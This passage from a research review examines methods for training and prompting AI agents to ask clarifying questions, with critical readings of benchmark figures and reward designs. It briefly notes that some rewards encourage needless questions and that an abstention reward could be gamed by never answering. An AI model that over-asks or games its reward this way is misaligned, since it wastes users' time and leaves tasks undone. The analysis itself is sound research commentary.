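Developers can also add standing instructions to a project, for example in the AGENTS.md file that Codex reads. Vaughan suggests rules such as "Do NOT guess", and justifies them with a 91% failure rate for guessing on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from *ClarEval*, which made its problems ambiguous on purpose, so it is weak evidence about ordinary requests. A blanket rule would also make an agent ask about details that don't matter to the user.

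Vaughan also provides a script meant to warn the agent when a task uses an ambiguous word such as "service" or "client". As printed, the script searches only the project's code and not the task itself, so a project with four "service" classes would trigger the warning on every task.

### Listing assumptions after the work

If questions would interrupt the user too often, the agent can finish the work and then list the choices it made. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code add-on that does this by combining the agent's report with an independent review of the request and the code changes. For each choice, the add-on aims to state what the request left open, what the agent did and what it could have done instead.

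In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library that fetches web pages. The agent wrote code that declared support for every format an underlying library could handle, including zstd. The add-on listed this among five decisions for the developer to review and wrote a test that would fail if the code added only Brotli. The coding took 40 seconds and cost $0.47, and the review and test took another 105 seconds and cost $0.23.

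The researchers also ran the add-on on 40 small changes to Python projects. It found 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account, so asking an agent to list its assumptions would have left out many of them. But the add-on found an average of more than six decisions per change, and each change was to a single function. The researchers didn't test how many of these decisions developers would read or want to change.

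## Training models to ask

Prompts and scaffolds don't change the model, so a model that asks poor questions may ask more of them when prompted to ask. Training can improve the questions, but only if it rewards good questions more than bad ones. Pass-or-fail rewards can't do this when nobody answers the questions.

All the experiments below used simulated users instead of people for both training and testing. The trained models are also small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the same training would improve a leading commercial model.

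### Early methods: judging a question by what follows

Suppose somebody asks for a pasta recipe and doesn't mention that they are vegetarian. A model is more likely to write a suitable recipe if it first asks about their diet than if it asks which pans they own. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, turned this idea into a training method. They paired everyday requests with descriptions of invented people, and had GPT-4 read each description and write an ideal reply for that person. Each round of training then had three steps:

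1. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters holds ten conversations about each request with a larger model that plays the person. It asks up to three questions in each conversation.
2. The software calculates how likely the original Mistral model is to produce the ideal reply after each conversation, and keeps the best of the ten.
3. The original model trains on the questions from the conversations that were best, and on the replies that the latest version wrote after them.

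After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's on 72% of the test requests. When other models played the person, the figure was 65% or 62%, depending on the model. The method may not need a stronger model to write the ideal replies. In a trial with Llama 3 8B, it worked about as well when Llama wrote them (65%) as when GPT-4 did (66%).

Most of the improvement came from learning to use the answers, and only a small part came from asking better questions. The researchers also gave the trained model's conversations to the original model and had it write the replies. GPT-4 preferred these replies at most 57% of the time, and only 50% after the third round, which is no better than chance.

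This method can also make a model lose the ability to answer and keep asking questions, as happened when Andukuri and colleagues trained on the questions alone. Training on the model's own replies as well prevented this, but the experimenters still set the length of each conversation, so the model could not learn that some requests need no questions.

Ordinary preference training has a different problem. Raters compare two replies before the user has responded to either. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) let the conversation continue after each reply before comparing the two.

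Suppose ten people ask who won last year's football championship. Six mean American football and four mean soccer. If the model asks which sport they mean, it then gives nine of the ten the right answer.

| Reply | People who prefer it at first sight | People who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names the American football champions | 6 | 6 |
| Asks which sport they mean | 4 | 9 |

A rater who sees only the first reply gets either a complete answer or a clarifying question, and the six people whose sport the model guessed correctly will prefer the answer. Once everyone has seen how the conversation ends, nine prefer the question and six prefer the answer.

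When asking and answering directly score the same, the method prefers the direct answer, so it doesn't favour a question when everybody means the same sport and the model would get it right. Apart from this tie-break, it applies no penalty for the extra message. It prefers a question that leads to the right answer for all 100 people over a direct answer that is right for 99, even though those 99 had to answer a question they didn't need. Zhang and colleagues also simulated one user for each accepted answer in their data, so a rare reading of a question counted as much as a common one. The lack of a penalty and the equal weighting both encourage more questions than real users would probably want.

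The researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 factual questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Models trained with their method matched the answers that different users expected 4–5% better than models trained on first-sight preferences. The method also improved accuracy in judging whether to ask or answer by 3% over existing methods.

These gains are modest. The researchers also started from models without assistant training, because the assistant versions had already learned from the same question collection. So the results don't show whether the method can undo an assistant's existing habit of answering directly.

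### Rewarding questions that find blockers

Scale Labs used a more direct reward to train a model on HiL-Bench. Each question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated a question about a resolved blocker. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of blockers it had found:

reward = 0.3 × relevant questions − 0.1 × wasted questions + share of blockers found

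Ask-F1 gives a single score for the whole task, which is little help in identifying which questions were good. The new reward gives feedback on every question. The table compares the two for a task with five blockers, assuming each relevant question finds a different one.

| What the agent asks | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| One relevant question | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 relevant questions and 46 wasted ones | −2.6 | 14.5% |
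| 5 relevant questions and 5 wasted ones | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 relevant questions | 2.5 | 100% |

The reward also fixes an oddity of Ask-F1, which penalises a wasted question as much as a missed blocker. In a task with four blockers, finding one more earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, while a wasted question loses 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker (0.1/0.65). That threshold is reasonable when one missed blocker ruins the task, but it could teach a model to ask speculative questions.

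(The researchers added a rule that the model gets the final bonus only if it finds at least one blocker, and they credit this rule with discouraging silence. It changes nothing, because the share of blockers found is already zero when the model finds none.)

The researchers trained Qwen3 32B separately on database tasks and software tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each domain. On the test tasks, the trained models asked more relevant questions, found more blockers and passed more tasks. The models weren't rewarded for completing tasks, so the higher pass rate suggests that better information was enough to help. The text of the paper doesn't give the size of these gains. With only 30 test tasks per domain, each additional task passed raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

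The model trained on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Scale Labs concludes that the models learned to recognise uncertainty they couldn't resolve themselves, which would be useful in any domain. A simpler possibility is that they learned to expect a few blockers in every task. A test on complete instructions could distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

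### Rewarding questions that are likely to be useful

It is easy to reward an agent for finding a blocker when annotators have listed all the blockers in advance. Ordinary software issues have no such list, so the obvious alternative is to reward a question if the agent goes on to fix the bug. That would require a great deal of compute, because the coding agent may take 30 steps per attempt and training requires many attempts.

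In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used measures that are easier to compute, based on their research into which details matter and which questions users can answer. They trained Qwen3 8B only to write questions. A simulated user answers the questions, and then a separate coding agent, which the training doesn't change, works on the issue.

The model began by imitating 3,000 examples of questions about incomplete issues. After this stage, it often asked about details the issue already contained, or asked generic questions that would suit any bug report. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues, scoring each set of questions in four ways:

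- **Non-redundancy** is the share of questions that the incomplete issue doesn't already answer.
- **Diversity** is the share that don't closely resemble each other or the model's questions about other issues.
- **Answerability** is the share whose answers appear in the complete issue.
- **Relevance** is the average importance of the information requested, based on the Shapley values from the same study.

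The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that does badly on an early measure gets zero and is not scored on the later ones. Without this rule, the model could raise its answerability score by asking for things the user had already written.

The next table shows how the coding agent did on 250 incomplete issues, depending on which model asked the questions.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Recovered share | Questions per issue |
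|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 38% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 69% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 75% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue, no questions | 41.6% | – | 0 |

The trained model led GPT-5 by three issues, so the two performed about equally well. Its other advantage, asking two fewer questions per issue, is more convincing. 26% of its questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On the issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, it asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions, all of which an ordinary user could probably supply.

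It is harder to say which part of the reward was responsible. The model solved 24.2% of issues after imitation alone, 24.4% when the researchers removed answerability from the reward, and 32.0% when they removed relevance instead. They conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent's work by cluttering the information it uses. But the versions without answerability and without relevance asked almost the same number of answerable questions per issue (0.85 and 0.86), and the version without relevance still led to 19 more solved issues. Something besides answerability, possibly chance, must have contributed.

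The trained model sometimes asks nothing, as on one issue where GPT-5 nano asked only about things the issue already stated and GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer. But only about one of the trained model's three questions per issue requested missing information that the user had. All 250 test issues were incomplete, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the model would bother a user who had already explained everything. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better at spotting missing information when that required a deep understanding of the code.

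### Comparing asking with carrying on

Even when a question is relevant and answerable, an agent that succeeds after asking it might have succeeded anyway. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what a question adds by running the same task from the same point with and without it.

In one example, an agent has to choose between two flights operated by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the traveller needs to arrive would help the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer would only reveal a preference that doesn't affect the choice.

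value of a question = average result after asking it − average result when the agent carries on

An agent that "carries on" can still choose to ask questions, so the formula measures only what this question adds. Under this formula, a question has no value if the model ignores the reply, whereas the usual value of information assumes that whoever receives the answer makes the best possible use of it.

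The value of a question can therefore change as the model learns. In one task, a user wants a script that calculates an average from a data file but doesn't specify the column. The original model wrote a script that always uses the first column. The trained model wrote one that lets the user choose a column by name, which makes asking which column to use much less useful.

Each round of training has four steps:

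1. The software lists up to six details that the agent could ask about at a given point in a task.
2. A small predictor, called the controller, estimates the value of asking about each one.
3. The model finishes the task five times from that point. It carries on without the extra question twice, asks a question that the controller tends to favour twice, and asks a different question once, in case the controller has underestimated it.
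4. The controller learns to predict the measured values, and the model learns from the results of the five runs.

Suppose the agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 in two runs where it carries on without asking, 0.7 and 0.9 in two where it asks about the arrival time, and 0.5 in one where it asks about the airline. The averages are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so asking about the arrival time raises the average score by 0.3 and asking about the airline doesn't change it. The two arrival-time runs beat the average for carrying on by 0.2 and 0.4, so training makes the behaviour in those runs more likely. The airline run matched that average, so training neither encourages nor discourages asking about the airline.

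Because the controller influences which questions the model tries, the questions it favours would have too much influence on training without a correction. Huang and colleagues therefore give less weight to questions that were more likely to be chosen. They prove that, on average, this cancels the controller's influence on the part of the update that comes from task results.

Once trained, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, as long as that value is above zero. It then recalculates the values using the user's answer. When no question has a positive value, the controller stops choosing questions and the model finishes the task, though the model may still ask a question of its own.

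The main experiments used Qwen3-4B. The table shows average results from three training runs on four of the ten tests, in percent.

| Training | Judging when to ask | Travel planning | Problems with missing information | Telecom support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 26.7 | 38.7 | 20.0 |
| Imitating examples | 77.5 | 50.5 | 43.9 | 21.8 |
| Rewarding results alone | 66.1 | 42.3 | 39.7 | 24.2 |
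| CLEAT | 84.0 | 63.7 | 48.4 | 24.9 |

CLEAT had the highest average on all ten tests, but its lead over the next-best method ranged from 13.2 percentage points on travel planning to less than one point on telecom support. In one problem, the agent had to find a number that satisfied an equation in modular arithmetic, but the instruction left out the modulus. The CLEAT agent asked for it and solved the problem. Agents trained with two other methods assumed a modulus and worked on the wrong equation.

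Rewarding results alone hardly improved the model's judgement about when to ask, even though a simulated user was available to answer. When given CLEAT's list of possible questions, a model rewarded only for results reached 70.0%, so the list accounts for about 4 points of CLEAT's 18-point advantage over rewarding results alone.

Most of what the agent learned was in the model rather than the controller. The trained model scored 63.7% on travel planning with the controller and 59.5% without it. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points on the six tests they tried. This fits the idea that a question's value changes as the model improves.

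The test of when to ask includes both complete and incomplete instructions. The CLEAT agent asked a question about 85.6% of the incomplete ones and made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions. Since the overall figure is lower, the agent must have asked unnecessary questions about more than 16% of the complete instructions.

Huang and colleagues' method is likely to cause some over-asking because it subtracts a penalty for each question only if the benchmark sets one. Without a penalty, a question is worth asking for even a tiny expected gain. Penalizing questions for the user's time they take, as in the example of the 3-minute question about pagination, would make the agent ask less often.

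Even so, the agent often failed to ask for everything it needed. It obtained 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54.3% for the untrained model. It resolved every gap in only 34.9% of the tasks with missing information, up from 24.2%.

It is unclear whether larger models would benefit as much. On those same problems, CLEAT's lead over rewarding results alone was 9.2 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 8.7 with 4 billion and 2.1 with 8 billion. On a related test, where the user's request contains a false premise, the lead was 0.5 points with the smallest model, 2.6 with the middle one and 2.5 with the largest.

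The method also depends on simulated users, and would be hard to run with real ones. A real traveller can't have the same conversation five times from the same point with no memory of the other four, as a simulated one can.

### Learning to wait for the rest of a conversation

In a sharded conversation, the missing details arrive whether or not the model asks, so the model mainly has to learn to wait. *Found in Conversation* presents a method that uses the model as its own teacher, since the model performs better when it gets the whole problem in one message.

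In the first stage, imitation, the researchers split school mathematics problems into pieces and trained the model to wait for all of them before answering. The example replies varied in wording, and the later ones sometimes asked for a specific missing detail. Imitation raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in sharded conversations from 44.7% to 55.6%, but models trained this way tended to keep waiting when they should have answered.

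The second stage runs the same model on two versions of a problem. The teacher, which is the original model, gets every piece in one message. The student, which is the model being trained, gets the pieces one at a time, with its own earlier replies in between. The software then compares the probabilities that the two give to each word of a final answer and adjusts the student to match the teacher.

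In the problem about Jay's snowballs, the teacher might assign a 90% probability to the correct answer, "5", while the student assigns it 40% because its earlier answer was 3. Training raises the student's probability for "5". The student gets this kind of feedback on every word, which provides far more information than a single score for the whole conversation.

This second stage raised Llama's accuracy from 55.6% to 71.7%. When the earlier replies came from a fixed script, accuracy reached only 60.0%, so the model learned much more from conversations that contained its own replies.

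The table shows the results for mathematics, in percent. "All at once" means the model got a list of all the pieces in one message. The last column shows how often the model still hadn't attempted an answer after the user had revealed everything. Where there are two figures, they are from before and after training.

| Model | All at once | Sharded conversation | Recovered share | No answer attempt |
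|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 → 52.6 | 39.2 → 60.4 | 100 | 17.7 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 → 72.3 | 44.7 → 71.7 | 100 | 22.2 → 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 → 82.6 | 58.9 → 78.7 | 76 | 5.0 → 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 → 77.8 | 54.4 → 77.1 | 82 | 12.4 → 2.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 → 88.0 | 61.2 → 82.4 | 75 | 13.1 → 1.9 |

The models recovered 75–100% of the performance they had lost when the problem came in pieces. Their scores on complete problems fell only slightly, except for the 3-billion-parameter model, which lost 7.6 points. After training, all five models were much less likely to keep waiting once they had every detail, so the gains didn't come from making them too cautious.

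Prompts did much worse. An instruction to wait until the user had stated every necessary value helped the two largest models, raising Phi-4 from 61.2% to 67.9%, but it hurt the other three. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 44.7% to 31.3%. Ordinary training with a larger model as the teacher didn't work either. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.7% when Llama 3.1 8B was the teacher.

Four of the five trained models also wrote 17–33% less text per conversation, over about the same number of messages, because they replaced long premature answers with short requests for more information.

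To adapt the models to other tasks, the researchers trained them on the final answers to 45 to 201 examples from each new domain. Llama 3.1 8B's score then rose from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries and from 45.0% to 84.9% on tool calls. Part of the gain on tool calls came from learning the required format. OLMo and Phi-4 ended up scoring higher than they originally had with complete instructions, because they had often broken the format rules before this training.

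A small test suggests that a model trained this way can cope with a less reliable user. In 200 conversations where the user gave false values and later corrected them, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% on the same problems without the mistakes.

The larger limitation is that this user reveals another detail after every message, whatever the model writes, so "I need a bit more information" works as well as a precise question. About 55% of the example replies used to teach waiting were statements rather than questions. A coding agent that learned only to wait would be little use to a developer who has gone back to other work and won't volunteer anything.

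Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to wait until it has enough information to answer. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy and Abstention Rewards* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues reward a model for answering correctly and for declining to answer when it can't yet know the answer. They train it with a curriculum, which starts with easier examples and moves on to harder ones, such as conversations split into more pieces.

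Pass-or-fail scoring gives a model an incentive to guess, which the abstention reward weakens. The reward has to stop once the user has supplied all the information the task needs, or the model could score well by never answering. To teach good questions, the reward also has to depend on what the model says when it abstains, since a model can abstain without asking a question.

*Found in Conversation* criticises using reinforcement learning on this problem because generating whole conversations at every training step takes a lot of computation, and because one score at the end gives little indication of which reply helped. An abstention reward for each message could reduce the second problem. The paper's experiments compare self-teaching with prompts and with a larger teacher, but not with reinforcement learning, so they don't establish whether self-teaching or reinforcement learning works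 better.
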